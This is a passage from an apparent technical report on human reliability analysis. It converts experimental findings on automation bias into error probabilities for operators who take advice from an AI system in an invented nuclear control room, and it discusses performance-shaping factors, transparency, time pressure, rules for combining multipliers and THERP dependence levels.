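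Stein cites three sources for the 6% to 11% range, which are a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, a 1999 trial of two diagnostic systems by Friedman and colleagues, and a 2005 study by Westbrook and colleagues. These sources are not independent. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, attribute the same range to Goddard's review and list the Friedman and Westbrook papers among the five studies the review draws on. Westbrook's team studied clinicians who searched online sources for answers to clinical questions, which need not involve a recommendation.

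Researchers call such a change a negative consultation. If they divide the number of negative consultations by all consultations, including those where the computer was right, the resulting rate depends on how often the computer was wrong. That rate is closer to q × a, the share of all decisions that go wrong after bad advice, than to a.

The ECG result, from a 2003 paper by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, is easier to use. If all the advice in the comparison was wrong, as Stein's description suggests, the doctors erred 52% of the time with wrong advice and 43% of the time without advice, which are a and u for that task.

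Another common figure comes from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. As Rosbach and colleagues report it, wrong computer advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so in the invented control room, where u is 0.05, a would be 0.05 × 1.26 = 0.063. An analyst who mistook it for 26 percentage points would enter 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31.

### Experiments with current AI advisers

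Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall. But in 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

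Because the experts gave percentages, their answers could shift part of the way towards the AI's. On average, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Suppose an expert's first estimate is 40%, which is correct, and the AI suggests 70%. With equal weights, the final answer is 55%. This is a failure if the treatment changes at 50% but not if it changes at 60%, so the analyst has to define failure before counting cases.

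*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The commission error rate was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference.

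These rates are far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment. One likely reason is that Kahn's participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while Skitka's students received the instruction as the event happened and were also using a joystick. An operator who reads the recommendation first, with 20 minutes to save the plant, is more like Skitka's students in this respect.

But the students had less at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The evidence was much weaker or absent when specialists did something close to their real work. But the pilots who shut down an engine were also specialists doing such work, so expertise and realism do not guarantee a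 low value of a.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to an AI when correcting them took extra work.

### From a published result to a value of a

An analyst should begin by counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong. The 7% from the pathology experiment is 38 reversals out of all 560 assessments. If the AI had been wrong on a quarter of those assessments, the reversals would be 27% of the wrong-advice trials. If it had been wrong on a tenth, they would be 68%. The analyst would also have to add the wrong-advice cases that the experts got wrong both times, because *a* covers every wrong answer given after wrong advice.

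The next step is to measure how often people fail on the same cases without advice. This rate is u, and the difference a − u is the adviser's effect. In Skitka's experiment, the effect on unannounced events was 41% minus 3%, or 38 percentage points. In the ECG study it was only nine points, although the doctors' error rate under wrong advice was higher than the students', because the traces were difficult and the doctors would often have misread them without advice.

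For the same reason, an analyst cannot move a straight from one task to another. The ECG study's 0.52 would be too high for an operator who fails only 5% of the time alone. One way round this is to calculate the share of people who would have been right alone but whom the wrong advice misled:

s = (a − u)/(1 − u)

The analyst then applies that share to the new task, using the new task's u:

a = u + s(1 − u)

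For the ECG study, s = 0.09/0.57 = 0.16. In the control room, this gives a = 0.05 + 0.16 × 0.95 = 0.20. For the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment, u is effectively zero, because students without the computer had no instruction to follow. So s = 0.65, and in the control room a = 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.67.

With q = 0.05 and b = 0.02 as before, the overall error probability is 0.029 if a = 0.20 and 0.053 if a = 0.67. Without advice it is 0.05, so the lower value of a favors using the advice and the higher value favors working without it. The calculation also assumes that wrong advice misleads the same share of people in both places, and that it rarely helps anyone who would have failed alone. No experiment described here tests either assumption for a control room.

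Omission and commission errors need separate calculations, because averaging Skitka's 41% for omissions and 65% for commissions would give 53%, which is not an estimate of either. The control-room computer always recommends one of two actions, so only the commission figures apply to it. If the plant also relied on the computer to announce a falling water level, the analyst would need a separate event for a missed alert, with its own q and a.

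Adjusting the adviser can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) points out that an alerting tool tuned to miss fewer events usually gives more false prompts. Handling these takes time and attention, so operators may search less thoroughly and overlook events even when the tool has worked correctly. Those failures belong in b. A developer can also make the adviser withhold its answer when it is unsure. The full title of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, adds that this increases false negatives.

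Alberdi and colleagues also warn against explaining every omission as complacency. An operator may search less, treat the absence of an alert as stronger evidence than the designers intended, or want clearer signs before acting without an alert. A comparison with unaided people measures the combined effect but does not show which of these changes caused it, so it cannot show whether the effect would occur on a different display.

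### Why a fall in average accuracy is not an HEP

The overall scores in Skitka's experiment don't show how often students followed bad instructions. Students with the computer responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. The computer helped overall, but the net gain of five events combines about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly with about six fewer on the 12 where it failed.

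Average accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong advice in the experiment, and a plant's advisory system will give a different mix. If the experimenters had made the same computer fail more often, it could have lowered average accuracy even if each student were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction.

A fall in accuracy measured only on wrong-advice trials is more informative, but it still gives a − u, not a. Stein cites a trial with written patient cases in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Entering 0.113 as a would leave out the errors the clinicians would have made without the AI.

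Ratios cause a similar problem when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. A probability can't rise tenfold for anyone who is already right more than 10% of the time alone, so the factor probably applies to the odds. If so, an operator with u = 0.05 would go from 19 to 1 odds of success to 190 to 1, and b would be about 0.005.

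### Allowing for the failures people have already seen

Experimenters need many failures in a short time to have enough errors to count. Skitka's computer failed 12 times in just over an hour of flying. A plant's AI adviser might work for years before it fails, and by then operators may have stopped checking it. Stein notes that an aid with 95% accuracy may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy stayed constant than with aids whose accuracy varied.

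The analyst therefore has to estimate how many failures the operator has seen. If the control-room computer is wrong 5% of the time and the operator has used it ten times, the chance that all ten recommendations were right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The next wrong recommendation will therefore probably be the first one the operator has received.

The best figure for that case is the error rate on each participant's first wrong-advice trial, if the researchers report it. If they report only an average, the analyst can test how much a decline over the session would matter. If each wrong instruction made Skitka's students 10% less likely to follow the next one, the six rates would add up to 4.69 times the first. Dividing the observed average of 3.92 wrong instructions followed by 4.69 gives a first-failure rate of 0.84. The 10% is invented, but a decline of 20% per failure can be ruled out because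 it would require a first rate above 1.

Using 0.84 instead of 0.65 raises the control room's overall error probability from 0.053 to 0.061. If the crew has recently seen the adviser fail, a is probably lower, but b may be higher because operators may also reject good advice.

### Novices, experts and crews

Experience usually reduces the effect of wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided answers. In a mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers erred on 80% of cases with wrong advice and very experienced readers on about 55%, although the two groups otherwise performed about equally well.

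Experts may also have less to gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. An analyst who lowers *a* for an expert crew should therefore also reconsider *b* and *u*.

Adding a second person may not reduce these errors much. Skitka and her colleagues repeated the flight task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped monitor the displays while also doing arithmetic problems. Overall, participants missed 31% of unannounced events and followed 54% of wrong instructions, with no significant difference between individuals and pairs. If the co-pilot had been an independent check with the same miss rate, pairs would have missed only about 10% of the unannounced events. An analyst should therefore not lower *a*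 just because two people are present.

Training about automation bias reduced commission errors. Students who had learned about both omission and commission errors followed 43% of wrong instructions, compared with 64% for those with ordinary training, but their omission rate did not improve. Neither telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to the display had a significant effect.

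### Ranges an analyst can use

The table shows each result converted to the control room's u of 0.05, before any correction for a first failure. For the invented plant, an analyst could defend any value of a from 0.20 to 0.67 and should report the result at both ends of that range. The adviser stops helping when a reaches 0.62, so the evidence is not enough to decide whether to install it.

| Situation | Share misled (s) | a when u = 0.05 | How far to trust it |
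|---|---|---|---|
| Students miss an event the computer did not announce | 0.29–0.39 | 0.32–0.42 | The upper figure has a proper control group. The lower one borrows that group's 3%. Neither applies to wrong recommendations. |
| Students follow a wrong instruction | 0.43–0.65 | 0.46–0.67 | Directly counted, but on a simple task with frequent failures. The low end requires training about automation bias. |
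| Pilots shut down an engine after a misleading alert | 0.67 to nearly 1 | 0.68 to nearly 1 | Professionals in a simulator, but Aviation Today's account is second-hand and covers one type of decision. Use as a high-end check. |
| Trainee doctors accept a wrong ECG reading | 0.16 | 0.20 | Has an unaided comparison, but rests on one study of a difficult task, reported through Stein. |
| Cadets or the public change their answer after wrong advice | 0.04–0.09 | 0.09–0.14 | Only for operators who decide before seeing advice, and only if the published rates count wrong-advice trials alone. |
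| Clinicians or pathologists abandon a correct answer | Unknown | Unknown | The published 6–11% cannot be converted without the number of wrong-advice trials. |

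## Choosing and weighting performance-shaping factors

The range for a in the invented control room, 0.20 to 0.67, comes from people who worked under very different conditions. An analyst who knows the conditions in a particular plant can try to narrow the range with performance-shaping factors. One factor might record whether the adviser explains its recommendations, and another how much time the operator has to check them. Researchers have proposed several such factors, but most lack a multiplier, and some describe things that belong elsewhere in the calculation.

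### What makes a factor usable

A usable factor has a definition, levels that an analyst can observe, and a multiplier for each level. The analyst must also check that no other part of the calculation already includes the factor's effect.

Checking time is a possible example. The analyst takes the minutes left when the recommendation appears, subtracts the minutes the action takes, and divides the result by the minutes an operator needs to verify the recommendation from the instruments. In the control room, suppose the recommendation appears after one minute, verifying it takes ten minutes, and the action takes five. That leaves 14 of the 20 minutes for checking, a ratio of 1.4. The levels could be "ample" for ratios above 2, "adequate" from 1 to 2, and "inadequate" below 1. An instructor can measure these times in a simulator with a stopwatch, whereas two analysts could easily disagree about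 whether an operator would feel rushed.

The multiplier should come from comparing error rates at two levels of the factor, with everything else held constant. Suppose operators follow 12 of 40 wrong recommendations when checking time is adequate and 20 of 40 when it is inadequate. The error rates are 0.30 and 0.50, so the multiplier is 1.67. But with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.95 to 2.9, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to nearly triple the error rate. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 2.0.

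Double counting is easy to overlook because a nominal HEP often has conditions built into it. HEART's task H already includes an accurate supervisory system, so an analyst who starts from it and then gives credit for accurate advice has counted the accuracy twice. Two factors can also overlap with each other. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, describes a check for such overlap in the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM). A panel of experts rates several tasks on each factor, and if the ratings for two factors rise and fall together too closely, the experts replace them with one combined factor.

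The reviewers also interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods. Most agreed that only a few factors matter much for any one action, and that these vary with the situation. They found factors that improve performance harder to handle than factors that degrade it, because the analyst first has to decide what normal performance is. This is simpler for an AI adviser's explanations, because the baseline is performance with the same adviser without them.

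### Why advice accuracy is not a multiplier

The adviser's accuracy is the most obvious candidate for a new factor, but its multiplier depends on a. In the original example, doubling q from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the overall probability of error from 0.034 to 0.048, a factor of 1.41. An analyst could therefore define a level called "low accuracy" for an adviser that is wrong twice as often, and a multiplier of 1.4 would be correct in that example. The table shows how the multiplier changes with a when b = 0.02.

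| a | P(error) at q = 0.05 | P(error) at q = 0.10 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 1.17 |
| 0.30 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 1.59 |

Doubling q doubles only the errors that follow wrong advice, so it raises the total error probability much more for operators who accept most bad recommendations than for those who catch most of them. The effect also depends on the starting value of q. Doubling it again, from 0.10 to 0.20, raises the error probability in the middle row from 0.048 to 0.076, a factor of 1.58. No single multiplier can reproduce these results, but the event tree produces all of them once the analyst enters q.

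The Electric Power Research Institute's cause-based decision tree, an older method that Baweja and colleagues describe, is a partial precedent. It lists misleading information as one of eight ways an operator can fail. Each way has its own tree of questions and its own probability, and the analyst adds up the probabilities that apply, so misleading information enters the total as a separate path to failure.

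Once *q* is in the event tree, the analyst must not count the adviser's accuracy again in the other ratings. For example, the NRC's IDHEAS method has a factor for the availability and reliability of information, which should then cover only the plant's instruments. Accuracy can still affect *a* indirectly, because operators who have often seen the adviser fail may check it more. The analyst should account for this by lowering *a*, based on evidence of how operators behaved.

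### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations seem a better candidate, because they are supposed to change how the operator uses the advice. If the adviser shows why it recommends the reserve tank, the operator may notice that the adviser has misread a pressure gauge. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested this idea with clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases.

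According to The Hospitalist, the study recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They read two cases without an AI, six with an AI's predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Of the 457, 226 also saw explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the AI had relied on.

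Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that researchers deliberately biased some AI models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, which should have alerted the clinicians. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73%, and the table shows how it changed with AI.

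| AI model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations appeared to recover 2.2 of the 11.3 points, but Stein notes that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice the irrelevant highlights and stop relying on the model.

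If the 2.2-point difference is real and the biased models were wrong in every assessment counted, they misled 0.113/0.73, or 15%, of the clinicians who would otherwise have been right without explanations, and 0.091/0.73, or 12%, with explanations. In the control room, where u is 0.05, these shares give a = 0.20 and a = 0.17, so the multiplier for explanations would be about 0.85. That is a much smaller benefit than the 0.5 that SPAR-H allows for a good interface. Because the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, a multiplier of 1 is easier to defend.

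Without explanations, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have (lower specificity), so the result is weak evidence for a failure event about missed diagnoses. The evidence also comes from an online survey and is limited to heatmaps, which show which areas influenced a model's output but not why. Written explanations might work better or worse.

Other medical results look more favourable but are less informative about wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so its results can help an analyst estimate b but not a. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction,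 and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not significant. These figures average over right and wrong predictions, so they cannot show whether the heatmap changed a.

### When transparency makes people agree more

Human-factors researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing and why. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports one of the more encouraging results. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how the computer weighed time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the calculations, the weather and other conditions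 the computer had taken into account, and the projected effect on both plans. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload.

The experiment had only two vehicles, so its measures translate directly into the event tree. The share of right advice that people accept is 1 − b, and the share of wrong advice that they reject is 1 − a. The same paper describes two earlier experiments in which transparency improved accuracy, mostly because people accepted right advice more often, and also made them more inclined to agree in general. In a third, people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

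A greater tendency to agree with advice is not always harmful. Signal-detection theory separates sensitivity (how well people tell right advice from wrong) from bias (how readily they agree). The table applies the theory's standard model to three control-room operators with equal sensitivity. The model assumes that an operator who receives right advice errs only by rejecting it.

| Operator | a | b | P(error) at q = 0.05 |
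|---|---|---|---|
| More sceptical | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| Original figures | 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| More inclined to agree | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

The operator who follows half of all wrong recommendations makes the fewest errors overall, because right advice is 19 times as common as wrong advice. The sceptic does worse than an operator with no adviser. But if the adviser were wrong more than about 7% of the time, the more agreeable operator would do worse than the original one. An explanation that increases agreement can therefore reduce errors with one adviser and increase them with another, even if its effect on the operator is the same. An analyst needs separate multipliers for a and b, because a rating such as "good explanations" with one multiplier for the whole HEP would hide this dependence on the adviser.

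More recent experiments don't settle how large those multipliers should be. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants in a ship-collision task which information an imperfect aid used. Participants followed the aid more often and performed better. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, also found that transparency improved the use of advice, but letting operators choose how much to see brought no further gain. In an earlier experiment, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid but not from a more reliable one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that people with a highly reliable aid may not read the extra information closely enough to catch the aid's mistakes. An adviser that is right 95% of the time is closer to the more reliable aid.

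### Transparency in nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three transparency experiments with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automatic functions, such as interlocks and protection systems, that control individual components, and the crews performed better with these displays. In the third, an automated system carried out whole procedures and reported on its work in a separate display, and the benefit did not appear.

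An adviser that diagnoses a fault and recommends an action is more like the third system than like an interlock, although it leaves the action to the operator. An analyst would need more evidence than the first two studies provide before giving it credit for transparency. All three studies measured how well crews worked with automation in general, so they do not provide a multiplier for a.

Most transparency experiments are limited because they do not have participants respond to proposals from the automation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that participants did so in only six of the studies it covered, or 35%.

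Defining the levels is also difficult. The best-known scheme, which US military researchers developed, has three levels. The first shows the system's goals, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its projected outcomes. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that designers had displayed different information for the same level, even within the laboratory that developed the scheme. Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence for the scheme's predictions "not compelling". The scheme's effects on workload were weak or limited to certain measures, and some experiments found no effect on people's awareness of the situation.

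An analyst could define levels that are easier to observe, based on what the operator can check. At the lowest level, the control-room computer displays only "line up the reserve tank". At the next, it also lists the readings behind the recommendation. At the highest, it shows the live gauges beside those readings, so the operator can see any discrepancy. Nobody has measured multipliers for these invented levels, but two analysts looking at the same screen would probably choose the same level.

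More information also takes longer to read. In an experiment with 34 ship navigators, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that showing a collision-avoidance system's reasoning increased the time needed to understand the display (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). For an operator with 20 minutes, an explanation that takes three minutes to read helps only if it shortens the instrument check by more than three minutes. Researchers at Halden have since begun to study automation failures directly. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning (2024) describes experiments with single operators on a simulated small reactor, meant to find out how such failures affect people and what might help them cope. His list of possible failures includes automation that gives operators misleading support.

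### Trust calibration and system maturity

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator relies on an adviser and how much the operator should. It is hard to turn into a factor because a single level called "poorly calibrated" could describe an operator who trusts too much or one who trusts too little. Excessive trust that doubles a in the control room gives an overall error probability of 0.049, while excessive distrust that doubles b gives 0.053. The two operators need different training, and an analyst could not tell from a shared multiplier which training to provide.

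Measuring trust is harder still. If the analyst measures it by how often operators accept wrong advice, the result is itself an error probability, and a multiplier based on it would count the same behaviour twice. A questionnaire avoids this problem, but people's answers may not match their behaviour, as with the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert. Skraaning and colleagues add that trust has many sources unrelated to what a display shows.

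Designers sometimes try to calibrate trust by showing the adviser's confidence in each recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested this, by labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident for about half the students. The labels brought no overall improvement. When confidence was low, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so a fell and b rose. The paper also describes an earlier study of aircraft icing, in which pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including correct advice.

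Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, propose a factor called system maturity for driverless vehicles that remote operators supervise. It covers the data the system has encountered, its performance in tests, and the range of conditions it is certified for. They present it as the machine's counterpart to a person's experience and skill, but do not give it a multiplier.

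All three parts of system maturity are mainly evidence about how often the system will be wrong. In the control room, a computer tested on few pump faults may well have a q above 0.05. The analyst should raise q or widen its uncertainty range. Adding a multiplier to the operator's HEP as well would count the same weakness twice. Maturity could also affect a, for example if operators check the system more carefully because they know it is new. That would be a separate effect in the opposite direction and would need its own evidence.

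Personal accountability has some experimental support as a performance-shaping factor. Stein cites work in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors, while merely following a checking procedure did not give the same protection. An analyst still needs an observable indicator of that feeling. A signature on a form is easy to observe, but it might show only that the operator followed the procedure.

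### Time to act and time to check

Time pressure can cause two different failures. The operator may run out of time before finishing the action, or may have enough time to act but too little to check whether the advice is right.

Suppose the control room had 12 minutes instead of 20. An operator who follows the recommendation at once needs six minutes, one to receive it and five to act, which is half the time available. An operator who checks the recommendation first needs 16 minutes, four more than are available.

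The time factors in the established methods were designed for the first failure. THERP's diagnosis table depends on the minutes since the event began, and SPAR-H compares the time available with the time the task requires. If the analyst counts six minutes as the time required, the adviser seems to remove the time pressure. HEART comes closer because its time condition is a shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors, but its multiplier applies to the whole HEP, whether the advice is right or wrong.

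*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra), which is part of the NRC's IDHEAS method, separates the two failures more clearly. It distinguishes the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available from the probability of a failure in thinking or execution. Suppose response times are normally distributed. If operators respond without checking the advice, and take six minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the chance that they take more than 12 minutes is about 3 in 100,000. If they check it, and take 16 minutes on average with a standard deviation of three minutes, the chance is 91%. Before starting the calculation, the analyst therefore has to know whether operators will check the advice.

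IDHEAS also has a factor for time pressure and stress, which affects the second probability. An analyst could use this factor to represent a lack of checking time, but an operator can be calm with no time to check or anxious with plenty. The ratio defined earlier measures checking time directly. With 12 minutes, the ratio is 6/10, or 0.6, which falls in the "inadequate" level.

Suppose that this level raises a from 0.30 to 0.50 and leaves b at 0.02. The overall probability of error becomes

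P(error) = 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044

The multiplier on a is 1.67, but the total HEP rises by a factor of only 1.29 because most errors in the original example follow correct advice. If the analyst applied 1.67 to the whole HEP, the result would be 0.057, and operators would appear to fail more often with the adviser than without one, when the failure rate is 5%.

Comparing 0.044 with 0.05 understates the adviser's benefit, since an operator without an adviser would also find 12 minutes harder than 20. If u stays at 0.05, the adviser's break-even error rate falls from 10.7% to 6.25%. If the shorter time doubled u to 0.10, the break-even rate would instead rise to 16.7%, so time pressure can make the adviser more useful even as it makes wrong advice more dangerous.

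Time pressure may also leave *a* unchanged. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure made errors after wrong advice larger but no more frequent. An analyst who relied on that experiment would use a multiplier of 1 and report 0.034, while one who assumed the effect above would report 0.044. Without data from the plant, the range should include both values.

The larger errors matter when a failure depends on crossing a threshold. In the earlier example, a pathologist who gave equal weight to a first estimate of 40% and the AI's 70% ended at 55%. If time pressure raised the AI's weight to two-thirds, the final estimate would be 60%, which is a failure if treatment changes at 58%. An experiment that counted only how often people moved towards the AI would miss this difference, because the pathologist moves towards it in both cases.

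Stein also describes two sets of experiments on risky choices. In one, time pressure had little effect when people could only gain but changed their decisions when they could lose. An operator trying to save a plant faces a loss, so this result gives some reason to expect time pressure to affect the operator's decisions. But these experiments tested choices between risks and do not give a value for reliance on an adviser. Ample time also does not guarantee careful checking, since the clinicians in Jabbour's study followed biased advice without the usual pressure of a hospital ward.

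Evidence on workload is less direct. The experiment with uncrewed vehicles measured how the display affected workload but did not vary workload to test its effects. Stein cites aviation research in which more automation reduced pilots' mental workload and also made them less vigilant towards their main flight instruments, so low workload is not a reliable sign that people are checking.

Some kinds of workload don't need a separate multiplier. In the original example, the operator has 14 minutes available for checking. If other alarms will take up six of them, eight are left and the ratio falls from 1.4 to 0.8, which moves the operator into the "inadequate" level. Adding a workload multiplier for the same alarms would count them twice. Mental fatigue after a long shift is different because it can make checking worse even when there is enough time.

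### How multipliers combine

When two factors apply, the analyst needs a rule for combining them. HEART, SPAR-H and extended CREAM multiply them. In the HEART calculation for the operator without a computer, multiplying the factors of 5 and 2.6 gave 13, and u was 0.039. If the analyst instead adds the increases, the combined factor is 1 + 4 + 1.6 = 6.6, and u is 0.020.

That choice alone could reverse the decision about the adviser, because an overall error probability of 0.034 with advice is better than 0.039 but worse than 0.020. Some of the developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed defended multiplication as conservative because it tends to give higher HEPs. But when an analyst uses the result as a baseline for comparison, an inflated u makes the adviser look better than it is.

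Multiplication has little else to support it. The developers generally said it was a convention inherited from earlier methods and gave no strong mathematical justification. Experiments on combined conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly favour adding, because two conditions together very rarely did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. But many of the studies examined only one or two factors, and nearly all the developers believed that factors influence one another in ways the methods ignore. Baweja and colleagues therefore leave the question open and suggest experiments that vary three factors at a time.

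Their review classes SLIM as the only additive method among the older ones. SLIM adds its weighted ratings, but it treats the sum as a measure of the logarithm of the HEP. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so SLIM's factors still have a multiplicative effect on the HEP.

The version of IDHEAS for assessing events, IDHEAS-ECA, uses both rules:

HEP = [1 − Π(1 − Bᵢ)] × [1 + Σ(Wⱼ − 1)] / R

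Each B is a base probability for one of three main factors: information quality, task complexity and scenario familiarity. The first bracket combines them as independent chances of failure. Each W is the weight of one of up to 17 other factors, and the second bracket adds up the increases they cause. R is a recovery factor. In a simulation by Baweja and colleagues, the share of scenarios in which this formula gave an HEP above 1 ranged from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending on the type of cognitive failure. Adding the weights makes these impossible results less likely than multiplying them would, but does not prevent them.

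Multiplying factors together can push a probability above 1. For most HEPs this happens only in extreme cases, because the nominal value is small, but for a it can happen with just two factors. Suppose that inadequate checking time raises a from 0.30 to 0.50, a multiplier of 1.67, and that never having seen the adviser fail raises it from 0.30 to 0.75, a multiplier of 2.5. The table shows the combined effect.

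| Rule | a | P(error) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the multipliers | 1.25 | Impossible |
| Add the increases | 0.95 | 0.067 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.875 | 0.063 |

The third rule multiplies the odds of error, which are the chance of error divided by the chance of success. An a of 0.30 has odds of 3 to 7. Inadequate checking time multiplies those odds by 2.33 and inexperience of failures by 7, giving odds of 7 to 1, or a probability of 0.875. The resulting probability cannot exceed 1, however many factors apply.

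SPAR-H already contains this rule. Its correction for three or more negative factors is the same as multiplying the odds of the nominal value by C, the product of the multipliers. An analyst estimating a has good reason to apply this correction from the first factor, but the multipliers must then be ratios of odds. Entering 1.67, a ratio of probabilities, for checking time would give a = 0.417, although a was 0.50 in the invented trial that supplied the multiplier.

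All three rules fit the data for each factor alone, so only trials that combine both conditions can distinguish between them. In the control room, researchers would give operators their first wrong recommendation when they have too little time to check it, and count how many follow it.

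## Setting the dependence between the advice and the human check

In the original example, the probability that the adviser and the operator both fail in the same event is q × a = 0.015, where a is the operator's error rate when the advice is wrong. A plant might defend the adviser by saying that the operator will catch its mistakes, but multiplying the adviser's error rate by the unaided operator's gives q × u = 0.0025, which is six times too low. In the risk model, the joint failure leads to an accident about once in 67,000 years, not once in 400,000.

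The multiplication uses u where it should use a, and a can exceed u for two reasons. First, the adviser and the operator may find the same faults hard or rely on the same faulty reading, in which case they would often fail together even if the operator never saw the advice. Second, the advice may influence the operator.

Swain and Guttmann made a similar distinction between common-cause and direct dependence, but thought it "not very useful" for human tasks. It is more useful with an adviser, because an experimenter can switch the advice off. Let w be the operators' error rate when they face the same faults without advice, counting only the faults where the adviser would have been wrong. The difference between u and w comes from shared causes, and the difference between w and a comes from the advice.

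### THERP's five levels

With THERP, an analyst can estimate a conditional error probability without data. The analyst judges how strongly failure on one task affects the next, picks one of five levels of dependence, and applies that level's equation to N, the probability of failing the second task on its own. The table uses N = u = 0.05 and keeps q = 0.05 and b = 0.02.

| Dependence | Equation | a | Joint failure | P(error) |
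|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.022 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0975 | 0.0049 | 0.024 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.186 | 0.0093 | 0.028 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.525 | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.069 |

The example's a of 0.30 lies between moderate and high dependence. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to use the higher level when in doubt. High dependence would raise a to 0.525 and the overall error probability from 0.034 to 0.045, which is still below the 0.05 without advice.

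All five equations can be written as N + s(1 − N), with s equal to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. This is the formula used earlier to convert experimental results to the control room, where s was the share of people whom wrong advice misled, so those results can be placed on THERP's scale. The ECG study's 0.16 is just above moderate dependence (1/7), and the 0.65 for students who followed wrong instructions is between high (1/2) and complete (1). High dependence is the only level between the two results.

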